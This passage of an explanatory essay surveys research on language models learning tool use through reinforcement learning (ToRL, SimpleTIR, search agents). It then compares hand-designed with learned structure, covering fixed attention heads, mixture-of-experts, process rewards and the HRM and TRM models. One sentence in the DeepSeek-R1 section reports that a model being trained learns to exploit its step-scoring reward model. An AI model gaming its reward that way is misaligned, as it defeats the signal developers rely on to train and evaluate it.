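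Rewards therefore doubled the use of code, but the model had started at 40 per cent. It had also evidently learned from earlier training that output follows code. After finishing a program, it began a block labelled "output", which the prompt doesn't mention. ToRL's software ran the program when that block began and inserted the real result where the model would otherwise have made one up.

ZeroTIR is a better test because it started from a general model. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), which introduced it, reports that code use first fell and then rose well above its initial level. The researchers think the model had to get better at writing code before using it helped. SimpleTIR's tests of an untrained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters fit this explanation. The model solved 51.9 per cent of MATH-500 problems in text but only 18.0 per cent with the interpreter, so rewards would at first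 have favoured answers without code.

*Agent RL Scaling Law* also reports on a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained without the interpreter and given it only in the test. This model scored 0.14 on a measure of code use, compared with 3.49 for a model that had practised with the interpreter on the same problems. The test allowed the first model 4 calls and the second 20, but that can't account for the gap, since the first hardly used the calls it had. Practice with rewards, rather than access alone, made the model use the tool.

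However, the models learned a simple strategy. In more than 90 per cent of correct answers that used code, they ran it only once, even when the limit allowed more runs. The researchers suggest that early attempts at several calls earned low rewards because the code was bad, so the models settled on a single call.

### Why several calls are hard to learn

In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to write and run code over several rounds while answering a question. Without special measures, the training collapsed. They trace the collapse to the tool's results, which can look very different from the text the model learned from. After reading such a result, the model is more likely to pick improbable tokens, which make its later text even more unusual.

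Improbable tokens can also cause very large updates. The size of a token's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

√(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

Here P(c) is the probability of the token the model picked, and the sum runs over every token on its list. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The expression is about 0.014 if the model picks the likely token and 1.40, about 100 times as large, if it picks the unlikely one.

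The reward made the problem worse, because when an answer ended in nonsense, training also made its good early rounds less likely. Models tended to revert to a single round.

Xue and colleagues solved this by excluding from training any answer that contained a "void turn", a round with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 50.5 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent with text-only reinforcement learning, and accuracy on MATH-500 with the interpreter rose from 18.0 to 88.4 per cent. The model had therefore learned, without examples to imitate, to benefit from a tool that had initially made it worse, although people had decided which of its attempts it could learn from.

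The software also stopped the model after each complete block of code, because the model might otherwise have invented the result. ReTool, ToRL and ZeroTIR interrupted their models too. All four methods leave the tool's results out of the loss, so training adjusts only the text the model wrote. None of them tests whether a model would learn to wait for the tool's result without being interrupted.

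Xue and colleagues say that skipping supervised examples encourages a model to find varied strategies, such as checking one method against another. That may be true, but supervised examples don't prevent such behaviour, since ReTool's model learned to repair its code after supervised training.

*SRPO* (2025) reports a more spontaneous use of code. After solving a maths problem, a model wrote a program, unasked, to check its solution. The model had also trained on programming problems, so it had already been rewarded for writing code, but using code to check a finished maths solution still looks like a discovery. Nothing ran the program, though, so the example only shows the model deciding to check with code, not carrying out the rest of a tool call.

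### New abilities or better habits?

Recent developers mostly start by teaching models how to call tools. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process for models that reason with code. Supervised examples teach the model the structure of an exchange with the interpreter, and reinforcement learning then improves how the model uses the interpreter. The Olmo 3 developers also wrote fine-tuning data for function calling.

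Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models used code more often to check and revise their work. Adding these behaviours to ReTool's training improved two of three models, but the third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than with the standard training. Deliberately teaching these behaviours therefore doesn't reliably help.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) isolates the effect of rewards after such teaching by comparing 100 task attempts by a fine-tuned model with 100 by the same model after reinforcement learning. Calls to a general command line fell from 22.6 to 13.9 per cent of all tool calls, and the model used tools made for the particular job instead. It also became better at rereading what it had written to a file and at recovering from a failed command, though recovery remained its weakest skill. The researchers suspect that such skills are hard to acquire from rewards alone. The model could already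 call tools before reinforcement learning, so these results concern how well it chose and used them.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that rewards can do more. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything to a base model's abilities in mathematics, and this study examines the same issue for search. Some questions need two searches in sequence. For example, a model has to identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. More attempts can't replace the second search, so Zhai and colleagues extended pass@k to pass@(k, T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of tool use each.

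They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one copy on 200 example searches and another with GRPO on the same 200 problems. With up to five searches per attempt, the models solved this many of 100 sequential questions at least once in 64 attempts:

| Model | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 73 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 |

With a single attempt, the starting model scored 36.3 per cent and the model trained with rewards scored 33.5 per cent. The trained model moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do.

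The evidence for this is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved. If each of those six questions was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. The gain was also no larger than on questions whose two searches don't depend on each other, where the score rose from 82 to 86, so rewards showed no special advantage when one search had to build on another.

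The study's explanation also sounds more like elicitation. Zhai and colleagues say that training shifted probability towards search strategies the model already had, without meaningfully enlarging the set. Neither the starting model nor the trained one gained much from more than two searches. In its successful answers, the trained model departed from the starting model's habits more in how it reasoned about the results than in what it searched for.

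The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. The model trained with rewards solved nine sequential questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse happened only once. Fine-tuning also made the searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 45 for the one trained with rewards. Imitating a small set of examples can evidently narrow how a model uses a tool, even when training with rewards on the same problems doesn't.

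The review *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view to Zhai and colleagues. According to the review, training with verifiable rewards has largely failed to take models beyond the limits of the base model, partly because models learn only from their own attempts, which rarely succeed. For tool use, results so far are much stronger on reliability than on new abilities.

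### What arises without examples

The evidence that language models discover tool use is strongest for deciding when to call a tool. ToRL and ZeroTIR greatly increased models' use of code without showing them worked examples, although ToRL's prompt asked for programs. SimpleTIR provides similarly good evidence that a model can learn from rewards to use a tool's results. Calls also became more reliable in these experiments, but the models could already write some working code. In all of the experiments, people supplied the knowledge that a tool exists and the step of stopping for its result, so the models did not learn either from rewards.

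"Without examples" here means without examples in the later stages of training. The web has many tutorials and forum posts that show a program followed by its output or error message. A base model trained to predict such text has already learned much of what an exchange with an interpreter looks like. Reinforcement learning in these experiments had to train the model to apply that knowledge to a real interpreter and to rely on the interpreter when it helped.

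A tool with an invented command language would be a better test, since no pretraining text could contain examples of it. Researchers would have to describe the commands in the prompt, because the model would almost never write a valid one by chance. They could then see whether rewards alone taught the model when to use the tool and what to do with the results.

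## What happens when people design the structure in instead?

Language models can use tools only because people build part of the behaviour. To find out how much more people should build, we can take something a model usually learns, design it by hand, and compare the two versions. Researchers have tried this with attention heads, reasoning methods and whole architectures.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and eventually a general method that can use far more computing power outperforms these systems. In chess, for example, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of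 the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that people should build in only the methods for discovering structure, mainly search and learning.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that the designers of successful image-recognition networks built in the idea that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Making a network learn this would multiply the cost of training. He also thinks "learned" systems involve a lot of hidden human work, because people choose the architecture and put what they want the system to learn into the training data. He calls this "sleight of hand" and wants researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

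Sutton and Brooks disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since Sutton accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which is the example Brooks uses. But Sutton's argument implies that hand-built structure should become less useful as data and computation grow, while Brooks's implies that we should find substantial human design even in systems that seem to have learned everything.

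### Fixing attention heads by hand

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, replaced seven of the eight learned heads in every encoder layer with simple rules. Three heads attended to the current word, the previous word and the next word. The other four spread their attention over the earlier context, the later context, or the whole sentence with more weight towards its start or end. For the earlier context, the weight on the word at position j, counting from 0, was

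(j + 1)³ / Σ (k + 1)³

where the sum runs over every word at least two places back. If there are three such words, they get 3, 22 and 75 per cent of the attention, whatever the words are.

The table compares translation quality, measured in BLEU, with all heads learned and with seven fixed. The test texts differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Training sentences | Translation into English from | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned |
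|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Korean | 6.67 | 8.43 |
| 133,000 | Vietnamese | 26.15 | 29.16 |
| 159,000 | German | 30.86 | 32.95 |
| 2.9 million | German | 30.99 | 30.61 |
| 11.5 million | German | 34.10 | 33.50 |

The fixed heads helped a lot when there was little data, but the advantage disappeared with millions of sentences. Raganato and colleagues say that fixed heads do no harm even with abundant data. That looks right for English to German, but from German to English they lowered the score by 0.6 points, or 0.9 with a variant of the rules. Models with a single learned head and no fixed ones did worse than the fixed-head models at every size, so the rules themselves were useful.

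This is close to what Sutton would predict. However, the researchers took most of their rules from studies of what trained heads do, so they were mostly building in structure that earlier models had learned.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) went further and fixed every self-attention head in both the encoder and the decoder. Each head put about 40 per cent of its weight on one nearby position, 24 per cent on the word on either side of it, and 5 per cent on the next word out on each side. Across eight translation tests, BLEU scores never fell by more than 1.2 points, and two rose slightly. The largest drop came on the largest dataset, which had 10.5 million sentences.

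They then also replaced learned cross-attention, which the decoder uses to look back at the source sentence, with fixed rules about position. Scores fell by roughly 5 to 10 points. On a small English-to-German dataset, the score dropped from 30.0 to 21.1, and restoring a single learned cross-attention head brought it back to 28.2. Languages order their words differently, so a rule about positions often can't find the word to translate next.

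Fixed self-attention probably works so well because the rest of the network makes up for it. Removing the feed-forward layers lowered an ordinary model's BLEU score by 1.8 points, but lowered the fixed-attention model's by 3.2. The fixed heads also learned what information to copy, since You and colleagues fixed only which positions they attended to. BLEU can also understate the damage. In a test of whether models detect that a translation has dropped the German word "nicht" (not), accuracy fell from 94.0 per cent to 91.4 with fixed self-attention, and to 83.2 with all attention fixed.

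The same reasoning suggests that people could build only half of the induction mechanism this way. A fixed rule can replace the previous-token head, but not the induction head, which has to look a different distance back each time.

### Teaching one head to follow grammar

A milder form of design leaves the head's parameters free but trains it for a chosen job. Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, trained one head to attend from each word to its grammatical parent, using sentences that linguists had annotated. The model's main task was to work out who did what to whom. The scores are F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the correct labels that it found:

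| | News text | Text unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| No grammar head | 83.7 | 71.5 |
| Grammar head | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Grammar head, overwritten with a separate parser's analysis | 85.0 | 74.7 |

Training the head to follow grammar made almost no difference by itself. The gain came from replacing its attention at test time with the output of a better grammar program. An advantage of designed structure is that people know what the head is for, so they can improve it without retraining the rest of the model. On development data, giving the head the linguists' own analysis raised the score from 82.2 to 86.8.

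But Strubell and colleagues had trained the separate parser with word representations from ELMo, an early language model trained only to predict text, while the models in the table used simpler word vectors. When all the models used ELMo, the lead over the model without a grammar head shrank from 1.3 points to 0.8 on news text. On the development data of a second benchmark, it shrank to 0.1. Strubell and colleagues suggest that, for that benchmark, ELMo already contained much of the grammatical information the parser could add.

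### Experts without assigned subjects

Designers can also build separate components into a model and let training determine what each one specializes in. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Most of its layers have 256 feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token.

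Like attention heads, the experts start with random parameters, and nobody assigns them subjects such as chemistry or French, despite their name. The router learns which experts to choose, and each expert learns from the tokens it gets.

Without further rules, this tends to go wrong. An expert that happens to get more tokens early on improves faster, so the router picks it more often, and the others hardly learn. Designers therefore usually add a balancing term to the loss, in proportion to

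N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and an even split, the sum is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert gets everything, it is 4. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different rule for V3. Its software adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chooses, lowering it for overworked experts and raising it for idle ones.

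Experts specialise in different things in different models. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found no clear pattern of specialisation by subject, such as biology or philosophy, in a model with eight experts per layer. The router did respond to form. For example, it often sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2024) found much clearer specialisation by subject in a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, where some experts mostly handled scientific papers or code.

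The balancing rule itself may explain some of this variation. In *Demons in the Detail* (2025), Qiu and colleagues point out that training software often computes the balancing term separately for each small batch, which may contain only a few texts. The rule is meant to keep every expert busy, but if those texts are all computer code, it penalises the router for sending them to a coding expert, which discourages specialisation. When Qiu and colleagues balanced the load across a much larger batch, the experts specialised more by subject and the models predicted text better.

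These studies mostly show which tokens go where, which is weaker evidence about what an expert does than ablating it would be.

### Scoring steps and searching for answers

DeepSeek tried to design more of R1-Zero's reasoning process. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes two such methods in a section on "unsuccessful attempts".

DeepSeek tried a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution so that a good step gets credit even if the answer is wrong. It gives three reasons why this didn't work well. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is right is difficult, since automatic labels are unreliable and human ones don't scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the scoring model, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek found the scores useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in reinforcement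 learning to justify the extra computation.

The second method was tree search, which had worked for Go and chess. The model splits its answer into parts, tries several continuations of each, and uses a second network to estimate which partial answers are promising. A chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens, so three tokens allow about 10¹⁵ continuations. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could expand at each point, but the model then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train, and the search depended on its estimates.

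DeepSeek explained its failures without giving detailed results, and warned that they didn't prove the methods unworkable. Other teams have had some success with both methods by avoiding one or more of the problems DeepSeek described.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used learned step scores, so people didn't have to label steps or define a good one. They trained a scoring model only on whether final answers were right, and scored each token by how much more probable it was under that model than under a reference model. They kept updating the scoring model during training, which makes it harder to exploit. Their method reached the same training reward about two and a half times as fast as training with rewards for the answer alone.

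Tree search worked for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean. Because the checker rejects every invalid step, AlphaProof needed its learned estimates only to guide the search, not to decide whether a proof was valid.

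Sutton counts search as a general method, so DeepSeek's failure with tree search doesn't support his argument, and AlphaProof's success with search doesn't weaken it. AlphaProof supports Brooks's argument at least as well as Sutton's, because its search depends on a formal language that people developed over many years.

### Two architectures built for reasoning

The most ambitious attempt to design reasoning in came from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network, HRM, with only 27 million parameters and no language training at all. It writes no reasoning trace. Its reasoning consists of repeated changes to two internal lists of numbers, which two modules update at different speeds:

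fast state ← L(fast state, slow state, puzzle), several times

slow state ← H(slow state, fast state), once

The developers modelled this on the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. They meant the slow module to plan and the fast one to work out details. Each pass consists of a few such cycles, after which the network produces an answer from the slow module's state. It can then make another pass from where it stopped, up to 16 in total. During training, the developers compared the answer with the correct one after every pass.

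HRM's main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM trained on about 1,000 examples and scored 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that are not public and then took the system apart. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the hidden-puzzle score was 32 per cent, which it calls impressive for so small a model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 per cent. The other tests used public puzzles:

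| Change to the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow a second pass instead of only one | Gain of 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Leave out 560 related training puzzles and keep only the examples from the 400 test puzzles | 31 per cent instead of 41 |

The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little, and its small advantage may come partly from the extra computation it uses. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, in which the network revises its own answer. Using the loop during training mattered more than using it at test time. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both made only one pass at test time.

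The last row shows that HRM mostly learned the particular puzzles in the test. It trained on their example pairs, though not on their solutions, and recognised each puzzle by a code number. It can't attempt a puzzle whose number it has never seen. The comparison with o3-mini-high is uneven because a language model gets the examples in its prompt and has to work out the rule as it answers.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the loop and removed most of the theory. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with two layers, which it uses for both jobs. She also drops the idea of a hierarchy. One state is simply the current answer, and the other is working memory. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. She tested the parts separately on very hard Sudokus, with 1,000 puzzles for training:

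| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| TRM with self-attention | 74.7% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The last row accounts for almost all of the difference between the two models. To save memory, HRM calculates its gradient from only the last step of each module. This is a reasonable approximation if the states have reached a fixed point, where a further step would change nothing. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM applies it after only four steps, when the states are still changing. TRM instead calculates the gradient through a whole cycle. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also found that HRM violates the fixed-point assumption, and that it tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches, which may be a wrong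 solution.

It is still uncertain how much of TRM's success on ARC-AGI-1 comes from its architecture. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025), which examines the released model, lists extra computation at test time and built-in knowledge of the tasks as other possible sources. HRM also depended on such knowledge. Its developers rotated, flipped and recoloured the training puzzles, which taught the network that these alterations don't change the underlying rule.

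Both Sutton and Brooks can cite these models as evidence for their views. The loop, which helped most, is a general way to use more computation, while the parts based on a theory of the brain helped little or got in the way. General-purpose language models have also overtaken both systems. But a network with 7 million parameters could compete with the language models of 2025 only because people had designed its loop, its two states and its training puzzles so carefully, and Brooks would want to count the cost of the larger models.

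### When design is worth it

Designed structure helped most where training data were scarce. A built-in rule such as "look at the previous word" helps a model trained on 100,000 sentences a lot but barely helps one trained on 10 million, because that model learns the same thing from its data.

Designing structure in also helps when people know the structure exactly and it doesn't change. Every Sudoku has the same 81 cells, so TRM did better on Sudoku with a simple layer that mixes fixed positions than with attention, which has to learn which positions to combine. Jolicoeur-Martineau kept attention for mazes and ARC puzzles, which have larger grids. Hand-built rules did badly where the right choice depended on the content, as with rules for cross-attention and for inserting "Wait" into a base model's answers.

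Design is hardest to replace with training when people need a guarantee, especially if the training objective rewards violating it. In a transformer's decoder, no position can attend to a later one. If designers left this to training, the model would learn to look ahead and copy the next word, since that would bring its prediction loss close to zero. More data and computation would only make it better at copying. Software that stops a model after a tool call also enforces a guarantee, as does Lean when it rejects an invalid proof.

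Designed reasoning doesn't automatically come with such guarantees. HRM's architecture ensures that it revises its answer, but not that the revisions lead to a correct one. Errors are also harder for people to find, because HRM reasons in internal states and leaves no written steps. Such steps are an unreliable record of how a language model reached its answer, but *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning in internal states removes the most accessible audit trail.

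Brooks's argument about hidden work applies most directly to the reasoning models. By Sutton's standard, the Olmo 3 developers left self-checking to learning, but many of the reasoning traces they chose for mid-training contain self-checks. They moved the design from the program into the data, where it is easier to overlook.
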